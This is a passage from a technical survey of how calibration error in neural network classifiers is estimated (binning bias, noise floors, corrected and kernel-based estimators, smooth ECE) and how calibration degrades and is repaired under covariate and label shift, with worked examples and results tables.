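A calibration error compares each confidence $c$ with the true accuracy at that confidence, $a(c)=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c)$, which nobody observes. Few answers in a test set share the same confidence, and we learn almost nothing about $a(0.8137)$ from one correct answer with confidence 0.8137. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) point out in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that one cannot estimate the error of a network with continuous confidence without assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, and that no one can verify this assumption in practice.

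Binning assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy is constant within each bin. Kängsepp and colleagues prove that computing a binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test data that runs parallel to the diagonal within each bin. A wide bin can therefore hide variation in the gap, while the gap measured in a bin with few examples is partly due to chance.

### Wide bins hide gaps that cancel

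Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give an extreme example of how binning can hide calibration error. A classifier gives 450 answers with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 answers with confidence 0.58, all correct. The true average gap between confidence and accuracy is $0.45\times0.52+0.55\times0.42=0.465$. But with ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 answers fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. Their average confidence is 0.553 and their accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003.

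Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never larger than the true error. They also show that for any choice of bins there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

They looked for the effect in an ImageNet network with 64.3% accuracy. They used 20,000 validation images to recalibrate it, 5,000 to choose equal-count bins and 25,000 to measure the error. The error appeared to be about 2% with 15 bins, and the estimate was at least twice that with more bins. However, using more bins also leaves fewer images in each, which raises the estimate for a different reason.

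### Small bins turn chance into error

Take a bin of $m$ answers from a perfectly calibrated network, all with confidence $s$. Each answer is right with probability $s$, so the measured accuracy has mean $s$ and variance $s(1-s)/m$. The gap is zero on average, but the RMS formula squares it first, and the expected square is the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{acc}-\text{conf})^2\big]=\frac{s(1-s)}{m}$$

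Hendrycks and colleagues used bins of about 100 answers. With $s=0.8$, the expected squared gap is $0.8\times0.2/100=0.0016$, so a network with no calibration error still gets an RMS error of about 4% and a mean absolute error of about 3.2%.

A larger test set doesn't help if each bin still holds 100 images. With 10,000 images there are 100 bins, and with a million there are 10,000, each just as noisy. The estimate varies less from one test set to another, but it settles at 4%. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, prove a general result of this kind and call the limit a "noise floor". Their version weights bins by width instead of by the number of answers. If the number of bins is fixed instead, the floor falls as the test set grows. For 10,000 answers in 15 equal-count bins, it is about 1.5%.

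The floor is somewhat lower when confidence varies. Its square is the average of $s(1-s)$ over all answers, divided by $m$. For a calibrated network, that average is the refinement term of the Brier score. A calibrated network that gives half its answers with confidence 0.95, 30% with 0.80 and 20% with 0.60 has a refinement of 0.12 and a floor of 3.5%.

For a miscalibrated network, the noise adds to the true squared gap. If the accuracy at confidence $s$ is $a$, the expected squared gap is

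$$(a-s)^2+\frac{a(1-a)}{m}$$

With an accuracy of 80% and bins of 100, this gives:

| True RMS error | Typical estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 4.1% |
| 3% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 20.4% |

The noise barely affects estimates of large errors, so it explains very little of the 23.0% that standard networks scored on CIFAR-10-C in the AugMix comparison. Estimates of small errors are much less reliable. A network with a true error of 3% appears only about a fifth worse than one with a true error of 1%.

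The floor also changes under distribution shift, because $a(1-a)$ is largest when accuracy is one half. If every answer has the same chance of being right, the floors are:

| Accuracy | Floor, bins of 100 | Floor, bins of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 0.6% |

If a network stayed perfectly calibrated while its accuracy fell from 95% to 50%, its estimated calibration error would still more than double. The estimate can even rise when the true error falls. Suppose the true error is 3% on clean images, where accuracy is 95%, and 1% on shifted images, where accuracy is 60%. With 100 images per bin, the estimates would be about 3.7% and 5.0%.

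Equal-width bins also bias the estimate. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated network with the confidence values of a CIFAR-10 ResNet. They drew a million test sets of 200 answers each, and the usual ECE with 15 bins was consistently well above zero. The bias is worst for perfectly calibrated networks because their true error is zero and a binned error can't be negative, so chance can only raise the estimate.

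### Choosing the bins

To examine how much the choice of metric matters, Nixon and colleagues built 32 metrics from five binary choices, including whether to use equal-width or equal-count bins and absolute or squared gaps. They used each metric to rank eight ways of recalibrating the same CIFAR-10 network.

The rankings differed widely. Temperature scaling ranked first of eight by ordinary ECE but fifth by the RMS error of Hendrycks and colleagues. This difference came from the bins, since temperature scaling still ranked first with equal-width bins and squared gaps, and still ranked fifth with equal-count bins and absolute gaps. Guo and colleagues had judged temperature scaling by ECE with equal-width bins, so its advantage over other corrections may depend partly on that choice.

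Equal-count bins also gave more stable rankings. When Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, the average rank correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. They also recommend squared rather than absolute gaps, but the evidence is mixed. Squared metrics agreed with one another better than absolute metrics did on CIFAR-10 (0.60 against 0.43), but worse on MNIST's handwritten digits (0.19 against 0.35). Their rankings were also less stable when the number of bins changed.

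A comparison of rankings can't show which metric is closest to the truth, so Roelofs and colleagues built a test in which they knew the true error. They took the outputs of ten networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidence and another to the accuracy at each confidence level. They used these curves to calculate the true RMS error and to generate artificial test sets. They then averaged each estimator's results over 1,000 test sets to measure how far it was from the true error.

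Every binned estimator was less biased with equal-count bins than with equal-width bins. As Nguyen and O'Connor had explained, this is because most of the confidence values lie close together, in this case near 1. The best number of bins grew with the size of the test set.

To choose that number automatically, Roelofs and colleagues proposed a method they call ECE-sweep. It assumes that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises, so a drop from one bin to the next is probably noise:

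1. Sort the answers by confidence and divide them into two equal-count bins.
2. Check that accuracy in each bin is at least as high as in the bin below it.
3. If so, add one more bin and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure, and compute the error with the last number of bins that passed.

On the simulated data, ECE-sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the estimator in the next subsection. Choosing by ordinary ECE gave the truly best recalibration method for 3 of the 10 networks, and choosing by ECE-sweep gave it for 7. However, accuracy rose steadily with confidence in every simulated curve, which favours ECE-sweep because it assumes this pattern.

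The assumption is weakest under distribution shift, which Roelofs and colleagues explicitly treat as negligible. A network may be most confident about a group of unfamiliar images that it gets wrong. If the more confident half of its answers is less accurate than the other half, the sweep stops with a single bin. The estimate is then only the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, which can be small even when the network is badly overconfident on some images, because underconfidence on others cancels it out.

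Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of bins by cross-validation instead. They fit binned curves to part of the test set and keep the number of bins whose curve best predicts which of the remaining answers are right. This method doesn't require accuracy to rise with confidence. They also found that smooth curves from standard recalibration methods, fitted to the test data, were usually closer to the true accuracy curve than binned curves were.

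Better bins can't make up for too little data. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues tested how many answers an estimate needs to detect miscalibration, allowing 5% false alarms. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. This matters for tests under shift, where labelled examples are often scarce.

### Subtracting the expected noise

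Since we can estimate the noise in each bin, we can also subtract it. Bröcker, and Ferro and Fricker, proposed this in 2012 for weather forecasts, and Kumar and colleagues brought it to neural networks. With $n_i$ of the $n$ answers in bin $i$, the corrected estimate of the squared error is

$$\hat{E}^2=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\left[(\text{acc}_i-\text{conf}_i)^2-\frac{\text{acc}_i(1-\text{acc}_i)}{n_i-1}\right]$$

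The subtracted term is the usual estimate of the variance of an average. In the 4% example, this term averages 0.0016, so the corrected squared error has an expected value of zero, as it should. For a network with a true error of 5%, the correction reduces the squared error from about 0.0041 to 0.0025, the square of the true 5%.

The corrected estimate still varies by chance, but more data now makes it more accurate. In the 4% example, the estimated squared error from 10,000 images is typically within about 0.0002 of zero, which corresponds to an RMS error of 1.5%. With a million images, the corresponding RMS error is about 0.5%. The estimated squared error can also be negative, in which case it has no real square root and the best one can report is zero.

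Kumar and colleagues prove that the uncorrected ("plug-in") estimate needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bins $B$, while the corrected estimate needs a number roughly proportional to $\sqrt{B}$. The plug-in estimate adds up a small upward bias from every bin. After the correction, only random errors remain, and these partly cancel across bins.

They confirmed the improvement on CIFAR-10. They recalibrated a network on 3,000 images, measured its calibration error on the other 7,000, and then estimated that error from smaller random samples. The corrected estimates were much closer to the measured value, especially with many bins or few images.

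The correction does not account for gaps hidden within a bin. Kumar and colleagues avoid these gaps by limiting the network's output to $B$ different confidence values. They fit a smooth recalibration curve, divide its values into equal-count bins, and replace each value with the average in its bin. Every answer in a bin then has the same confidence, so the binned error is the true error. With 100 bins, this method had a 35% lower calibration error on CIFAR-10 than histogram binning, an older method that outputs the observed frequency in each bin. However, it removes small differences in confidence, which can slightly worsen the Brier score.

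For ordinary networks, the choice between subtracting the noise and using ECE-sweep depends on how large the calibration error is likely to be. Roelofs and colleagues found that both methods were more accurate than the usual ECE, with subtraction working better for perfectly calibrated models and ECE-sweep for realistic, miscalibrated ones.

### Adding up the differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid bins altogether. They sort the $n$ answers from lowest to highest confidence and keep a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence. With $y_j=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

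$$C_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-c_j)$$

In a plot of $C_k$ against $k/n$, the slope over any stretch is the average gap between accuracy and confidence there. The line is nearly flat for a calibrated network and falls for an overconfident one. The plot's largest distance from zero, $\max_k|C_k|$, and its range, $\max_k C_k-\min_k C_k$, with $C_0=0$ included, both summarise it. They correspond to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Kuiper statistics, standard tools for comparing distributions.

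For a calibrated network, the random differences largely cancel in the running total. Its standard deviation at the end is

$$\sigma_n=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j(1-c_j)}$$

which is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. In a large test set, the expected maximum is about $1.25\,\sigma_n$ and the expected range is about $1.60\,\sigma_n$. For 10,000 answers at a confidence of 0.8, these are 0.5% and 0.6%, and they shrink towards zero as the test set grows. The known distributions also make it possible to calculate a p-value.

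The range equals the ECE when a network is overconfident at every level. In the three-level example with gaps of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.10, the total falls steadily to −0.06, so both measures are 0.06. The two measures differ when the direction of the error changes. If a network is overconfident by 10 percentage points on the less confident half of its answers and underconfident by 10 on the rest, its ECE is 0.10 but its range is 0.05.

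Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues compared binned and cumulative methods using a ResNet-18 and the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. For all classes together, the binned errors were fairly stable as the number of bins went from 8 to 1,024. For single classes such as "night snake" or "sunglasses", with about 1,300 images each, the binned errors varied greatly with the number of bins. The cumulative plot for the full set showed that answers with a confidence of at least 0.97, about a third of the total, were well calibrated, which was hard to see in the reliability diagrams.

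### Kernel-based errors and tests

Kernel methods compare pairs of answers. A kernel $k(c,c')$ is a function that is large when two confidence values are close and small when they are far apart. A kernel-based estimate of squared calibration error is

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}(y_i-c_i)\,k(c_i,c_j)\,(y_j-c_j)$$

If a network is overconfident when its confidence is near 0.9, the differences $y-c$ for those answers tend to be negative, so the product of two answers' differences is positive on average. If the network is calibrated, the differences average zero at every confidence level, and so do the products for separate answers. The formula never multiplies an answer's difference by itself, so it has no noise floor.

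Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain introduced an error of this type in 2018, and Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah extended it to the whole vector of probabilities in 2019. But this error is a different quantity from ECE, as Berta, Braun and colleagues point out in *V-ECE* (2026). Its size depends on the kernel, so one can't read it as an average gap in percentage points.

Kernel errors are therefore most useful for testing whether a model is calibrated at all. But Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) note in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* that such tests may reject every sufficiently sophisticated model, which wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

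Moskvichev and Sejdinovic also argue that both ECE and the earlier kernel errors are poorly suited to ranking models, because they depend on how often each model makes each prediction. Suppose two networks are both right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.9 and 60% of the time at 0.6. If one gives 90% of its answers at 0.9 and the other only 10%, their ECEs are 0.09 and 0.01. Their proposed alternative, the conditional kernel calibration error, depends less on this spread. It estimates two functions of the predicted vector $Q$, one for the actual labels $Y$ and one for labels $Z$ drawn from the model's own probabilities, and measures the squared distance between them:

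$$\text{CKCE}=\big\|\mathcal{C}_{Y\mid Q}-\mathcal{C}_{Z\mid Q}\big\|^2$$

In their experiments, it ranked models more consistently than the other measures and was more robust under distribution shift.

ECE's dependence on the spread is a flaw for some purposes but not others. A user of the first network in the example gets overconfident answers nine times as often as a user of the second, and ECE reflects that. But the two networks are equally good for someone who wants to know whether a confidence of 0.9 can be trusted wherever it occurs. This distinction matters under shift, where ECE can change merely because a network uses some confidence levels more often.

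Some methods smooth the bins without comparing pairs. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), Karandikar, Cain and colleagues let each answer belong partly to several bins, with weights proportional to $e^{-(c-\xi_j)^2/T}$ for a bin centred at $\xi_j$. Ordinary bins give a training algorithm no useful gradient, because a tiny change in confidence usually leaves an answer in the same bin. With soft bins, a network can train directly on its calibration error. On CIFAR-100, training on soft calibration measures lowered ECE by 82%, with a 0.7% relative loss of accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues had warned that training on naive estimates from fewer than about 1,000 examples at a time is potentially flawed, because much of the measured error is noise.

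### Distance from calibration

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in a predictor's outputs can cause a large change in its ECE, which many theorists consider a defect. Suppose an event happens in half of all cases, and a predictor outputs $0.5-\varepsilon$ whenever the event will not happen and $0.5+\varepsilon$ whenever it will, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The observed frequency is 0 at the first output and 1 at the second, so the ECE is $0.5-\varepsilon$. Moving every output by $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 reduces the ECE to zero.

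Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use this example to show that ECE can jump when predictions barely change. Binned ECE can also jump, depending on the number of equal-width bins. With an even number, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two outputs and the measured error is about 0.5. With an odd number, both outputs fall in the same bin and the error is 0.

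Błasiok and colleagues propose to measure how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. For a predictor $f$, the distance from calibration is

$$\text{dCE}(f)=\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-g(x)|$$

This is the average change needed to reach the nearest calibrated predictor $g$. In the example it is at most $\varepsilon$. It is never larger than the ECE, so a model with a low true ECE is also close to calibrated in this sense.

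The distance is hard to measure, partly because predictions and outcomes alone don't determine it. The nearest calibrated predictor might give different outputs to inputs that now get the same prediction, and whether it can do so depends on the inputs. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a measure based only on predictions and outcomes can at best determine the distance up to a square. If such a measure is 0.01, for example, the true distance could be on the order of 0.1. According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), Gopalan, Stavropoulos and co-authors found that for a related measure, the upper distance, the number of examples needed to tell a large value from a small one grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

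Three measures reach or approach the best possible accuracy:

- *Smooth calibration error* looks for a weighting $w$ of the confidence scale that makes the average of $w(c)\,(y-c)$ as large as possible. The weight must stay between −1 and 1 and can't change faster than $c$ does. In the example, the weights at the two outputs can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the error is only about $\varepsilon/2$.
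- *Laplace kernel error* is the kernel error described above with a kernel that falls off as $e^{-|c-c'|}$. The more common Gaussian kernel doesn't have the same guarantee.
- *Interval calibration error* uses bins with random widths and a random starting point, and adds the average bin width to the result.

Błasiok and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to keep ordinary bins shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the ECE. The sum is an upper bound on the distance. With 15 equal-width bins, however, the added width is 6.7 percentage points, more than the ECE of many of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested.

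### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed a more practical measure in 2023, called smooth ECE. It spreads each difference $y_i-c_i$ over nearby confidence levels with a bell-shaped kernel $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, and then adds up the absolute values:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\right|dt$$

Differences of opposite sign cancel if they are much closer together than $\sigma$. As Lane explains, the method reflects the kernel at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside the scale, and the user doesn't have to choose $\sigma$. The method searches for the value of $\sigma$ that equals the resulting error. A worse calibrated model therefore gets a wider kernel.

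With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the predictor in the example has an ECE of 0.49 and a distance from calibration of at most 0.01. Its smooth ECE is about 0.06 and falls to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) takes a related approach. It adds a small amount of random noise to the model's raw score before computing ECE, and proves that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Here the user does have to choose $\sigma$, as with the width of a kernel.

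ECE may be right to report a large error in the $0.5\pm\varepsilon$ example. The predictor's outputs identify the outcome every time, but they all stay close to 0.5. Replacing them with 0 and 1 would lower the Brier score from about 0.25 to 0, and the large ECE correctly indicates that this improvement is available. The distance from calibration measures the smallest change that would make the outputs calibrated, even if the result is an uninformative 0.5 every time. The distance seems more relevant to a user who takes the stated probabilities at face value, while ECE may be more useful to a developer who can recalibrate the model.

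### Estimating the error by trying to correct it

The most accurate recent estimators use this link between calibration error and recalibration. For the squared error, the link is the identity described in an earlier section: the error equals the drop in the Brier score when we replace every confidence with the true accuracy at that level. Berta and colleagues extend the idea to the absolute gap. If $g$ is any recalibration function,

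$$\text{ECE}=\max_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(g(c)-c)\,(y-c)\big]$$

The function $g$ only has to say in which direction the network errs at each confidence level. Where it is right, the product $\operatorname{sign}(g(c)-c)\,(y-c)$ averages the size of the gap, and where it is wrong it averages minus that size. Their estimator, V-ECE, works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled test data into several parts.
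2. Fit a recalibration function on all parts but one. V-ECE starts from temperature scaling and refines it with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.
3. Use this function to predict, for each answer in the remaining part, whether the network is over- or underconfident.
4. Average the signed differences $y-c$ over that part, and repeat for the others.

Binned ECE has the same form, except that the sign for each bin comes from the outcomes in that bin. The sign therefore always matches the measured gap, even when the gap is pure chance, which biases the estimate upward. V-ECE takes the sign from other data. Its expected value is zero for a perfectly calibrated network and no larger than the true error for any other network.

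Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on data based on real classifiers, with outcomes simulated so that the true error was known. It was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems and the most accurate of 5 for problems with more classes. It can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately. But it misses any miscalibration that its recalibration function fails to learn, which is more likely with a small test set. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest case.

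*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) starts by estimating refinement. The Brier score consists of calibration error and refinement, so an estimate of one gives an estimate of the other. The estimators use kernel smoothing, and their bias approaches zero as the test set grows.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Most of these measures combine errors in both directions into one positive number. In 2025, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, proposed a signed measure for safety-critical uses, the Entropic Calibration Difference. For a two-class model that gives an event the probability $p_i$,

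$$\text{ECD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

It is positive when a model is overconfident, negative when it is underconfident, and zero on average when it is calibrated. It needs no bins and gives heavy weight to confident mistakes.

A model can score zero without being calibrated, however, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half of a model's predictions are 0.9, with the event happening 85% of the time, and half are 0.7, with the event happening 83% of the time. The ECD is almost zero, although the gaps average 9 percentage points in size. At the same confidence level, gaps of equal size in opposite directions cancel completely. For predictions of 0.9, a frequency of 0.85 adds as much to the score as a frequency of 0.95 subtracts. The ECD is better used alongside an ordinary calibration error than in place of one.

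### What to report

A calibration error is hard to interpret without some information about how the researchers computed it. A useful report would state:

- **The quantity.** Whether the error concerns the top answer or every class, and whether it averages absolute or squared gaps.
- **The estimator.** The type of bins, their number and how many answers each one holds, or the kernel and its width. It should also say whether the estimate includes a correction for noise.
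- **The test data.** The number of labelled examples, the kind of shift, and the share of out-of-class inputs, if any.
- **The noise floor.** A simple way to find it is to keep the network's confidence values, draw each answer as right with a probability equal to its confidence, and recompute the error. Repeating this many times shows what a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidence values would score.
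- **The uncertainty of the estimate.** Resampling the test data (bootstrapping) is common, but with a plug-in estimate it adds the noise a second time. In the 4% example, the resampled errors would average about 5.7%, so it is better to resample with a corrected estimator.
- **Accuracy and average confidence.** Together they show whether the network is overconfident or underconfident overall.
- **A measure of how informative the confidence is**, such as the Brier score or its refinement term. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smooth ECE plots alone made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods, because they don't show this.

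A comparison of calibration error on clean and shifted data should use the same estimator and number of examples for both. The noise floor still differs if accuracy differs, so each dataset needs its own noise floor estimate.

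## 2020 to 2026: why calibration is lost under shift, and attempts to restore it

Covariate shift does not change each input's label probabilities, but it can still break calibration by changing the mix of inputs that receive the same confidence.

Suppose a network gives 1,000 photographs a confidence of 0.8. Half of them are sharp, and it is right on 95% of those. The other half are dim, and it is right on 65%. In total, 475 + 325 = 800 answers are right, so the network is calibrated at this confidence level. If 900 of the next 1,000 photographs given a confidence of 0.8 are dim, only 95 + 585 = 680 answers are right. The network is now overconfident by 12 percentage points, although the network itself has not changed. If 900 are sharp instead, it is right on 92% and underconfident.

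### When calibration survives

Researchers call the data on which a model was trained and calibrated the source, and the new data the target. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the network's answer to input $x$ is right, and let $w(x)=p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ be how much more common $x$ is in the target than in the source. If the network is calibrated on the source, its accuracy on target inputs with confidence $c$ is

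$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_s[w\,\eta\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_s[w\mid c]}=c+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_s(w,\eta\mid c)}{\mathbb{E}_s[w\mid c]}$$

In the example, $w$ is 0.2 for sharp photographs and 1.8 for dim ones, and the last term is −0.12. Calibration survives covariate shift exactly when this term is zero at every confidence level. This is guaranteed if the confidence is right for each input, so that $\eta(x)=c$, or if the shift changes only how often each confidence level occurs and not the mix of inputs within each level. Otherwise the term is zero only by coincidence, such as when the effects of having more of both the easiest and the hardest inputs cancel out.

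Moskvichev and Sejdinovic simulated a case where the mix of inputs behind each output cannot change. The input is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, the true probability of the event is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the model outputs $1/(1+e^{-5x})$. Each output comes from only one value of $x$, so the gap between the output and the true probability stays the same wherever the inputs are concentrated. Their conditional measure stayed constant as the inputs moved, while ECE varied with how often the large gaps occurred. They expected similar stability when they brightened or darkened ImageNet photographs by up to 50%, and their measure barely changed. This stability is not guaranteed for photographs, because many different images can produce almost the same output.

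### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Someone deploying a model can usually collect plenty of target inputs but few labels. Without further assumptions, those inputs cannot restore calibration, however many there are. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with two possible worlds. All target inputs look identical in both, but 25% of them are positive in world A and 75% in world B. Any method that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data receives the same data in both worlds, so it must output the same probability $q$. Its calibration error is $|q-0.25|$ in A and $|q-0.75|$ in B, and at least one of these is 0.25 or more.

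Estimating the error is just as hard. A model that outputs 0.75 is perfectly calibrated in world B and wrong by 0.5 in world A, and nothing in the unlabelled data tells the two apart. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) makes the general point that adapting to a new domain is an underspecified problem unless one assumes some relation between source and target. Each repair below therefore depends on an assumption or on target labels:

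| Repair | Data from the target | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled inputs | Each input keeps its label probabilities, and the source covers all target inputs |
| Label-shift correction | Unlabelled inputs | Each class looks the same as before, and there are no new classes |
| Calibration across several domains | None | The target differs from the training domains in the ways they differ from each other |
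| Recalibration on the target | A few labelled examples | The labelled examples are representative |

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes the source resemble the target by counting some source examples more than others. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, apply it to the loss $\ell$ that a recalibration method minimises, such as the negative log-likelihood in temperature scaling:

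$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{p_t(x)\,p_t(y\mid x)}{p_s(x)\,p_s(y\mid x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_s[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)]$$

The label probabilities cancel because covariate shift leaves them unchanged. In the photograph example, weighting the source answers gives the correct target accuracy without any target labels: $0.5\times0.2\times0.95+0.5\times1.8\times0.65=0.68$.

To find the weights, Pampari and Ermon train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the source and target samples are the same size and this classifier gives $x$ a probability $d$ of coming from the target, the weight is $d/(1-d)$. For example, if the source sample has 500 dim photographs and the target sample has 900, then $d=900/1400\approx0.643$ for a dim photograph, and its weight is 1.8, the ratio of 900 to 500.

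Large weights make the estimate unreliable. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. In the photograph example, 1,000 labelled source images have an effective sample size of about 610. If a type of image made up 1% of the source and 99% of the target, it would be only about 10. If the source contained no images of that type, no weighting could help. This seriously limits weighting under severe blur or noise, which a clean source dataset may not contain.

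Pampari and Ermon first tested the method with known weights. They trained small networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and changed the ratio of the two classes between source and target. The table gives the target ECE, in percent, for different ways of fitting the temperature.

| Source ratio | Target ratio | No correction | Source, unweighted | Source, weighted | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
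| 1:4 | 4:1 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2:5 | 3:4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5:1 | 1:3 | 14.2 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2:3 | 5:1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Weighting did almost as well as using target labels. But changing the class ratio is label shift, and it is also covariate shift here only because each of these images belongs unambiguously to one class. The weights were also exact, because Pampari and Ermon had chosen the ratios themselves.

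With estimated weights, the results were much less consistent. Pampari and Ermon tried 20 transfers between image collections, such as from clip art to product pictures or from one set of handwritten digits to another. Weighting lowered ECE in 11 transfers and raised it in 9, compared with an unweighted temperature. It helped more with Platt scaling, lowering ECE in 18 of the 20. In this multi-class form, Platt scaling fits a small logistic regression to the network's outputs. Their controlled tests suggest that the likely causes of failure are too few validation examples, which could make weighting worse than no weighting, and noisy weights, which could make it worse than no recalibration.

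To increase the overlap between source and target, they computed the weights from a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. The covariate-shift assumption must then hold for the features, but two images with the same features may still have different label probabilities in the two domains.

*Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) estimates the network's accuracy on the target without importance weights, by adjusting its accuracy on the source. It then calibrates the network's confidence to match that estimate. The paper reports much better results than importance weighting on several standard datasets. The two-worlds argument still applies, because the adjustment can't be right in both worlds.

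### Correcting for new class frequencies

Under label shift, even a model with the right probability for every source input loses its calibration. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, illustrate this with two classes that are equally common in the source but make up 20% and 80% of the target. If $w_y=p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ is the change in the frequency of class $y$, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probabilities:

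$$p_t(y\mid x)=\frac{w_y\,p_s(y\mid x)}{\sum_k w_k\,p_s(k\mid x)}$$

Here the weights are 0.4 and 1.6. An input that had a 50% chance of belonging to the more common class now has an 80% chance, and one that had a 20% chance now has a 50% chance. In their example, recalibration with estimated weights made a simple classifier almost perfectly calibrated, and using the true weights instead was hardly any better.

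Correcting for label shift requires only one weight per class, which is much easier to estimate than a weight for every input. One method uses the classifier's known error rates. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, and in winter it flags 42% of all patients. If $s$ is the share with pneumonia, then $0.9s+0.1(1-s)=0.42$, so $s=0.4$. The calculation works even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it assumes that the two error rates haven't changed.

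Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, use such weights to estimate the target calibration error itself. For class $k$ and a bin $b$ of predicted probabilities, the estimated frequency of the class is

$$w_k\cdot\frac{\text{share of source examples that are in bin } b \text{ and class } k}{\text{share of target examples in bin } b}$$

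Computing the numerator requires source labels, but the denominator can be computed from target predictions alone. Comparing this frequency with the predicted probabilities gives the error. They tested the estimate on predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews and recognising animals in camera-trap photographs (iWildCam), using target data in which every class was equally common. The table gives the class-wise ℓ2 calibration error, averaged over classes and multiplied by 100, so the values aren't comparable with top-answer ECE.

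| Task | Model | Source error | True target error | Estimate without target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Amazon | DistilRoBERTa | 1.71 | 3.50 | 3.36 |
| Amazon | BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Amazon | DistilBERT | 2.37 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| iWildCam | ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| iWildCam | ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| iWildCam | ViT-Large (384) | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
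| iWildCam | Swin-Large | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.17 |

All the estimates are closer to the true error than the source error is, although the one for ViT-Large is 28% too high. Popordanoska and colleagues created the shift by removing examples from the more common classes, which guarantees that the label-shift assumption holds. The experiment therefore tests the estimator but provides little evidence about how often real shifts take this form.

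In *LaSCal* (2024), the same group recalibrated the model by choosing the temperature that minimises the estimate. When all $K$ classes are equally common in the target, however, an extremely high temperature gives every class a probability of $1/K$, which reduces the class-wise error to zero but makes the confidence useless. The recalibrated model's refinement is therefore also worth checking on labelled source data. In *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) studied streaming unlabelled data and used a separate calibrated classifier only to estimate the current class frequencies.

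### Calibration across several training domains

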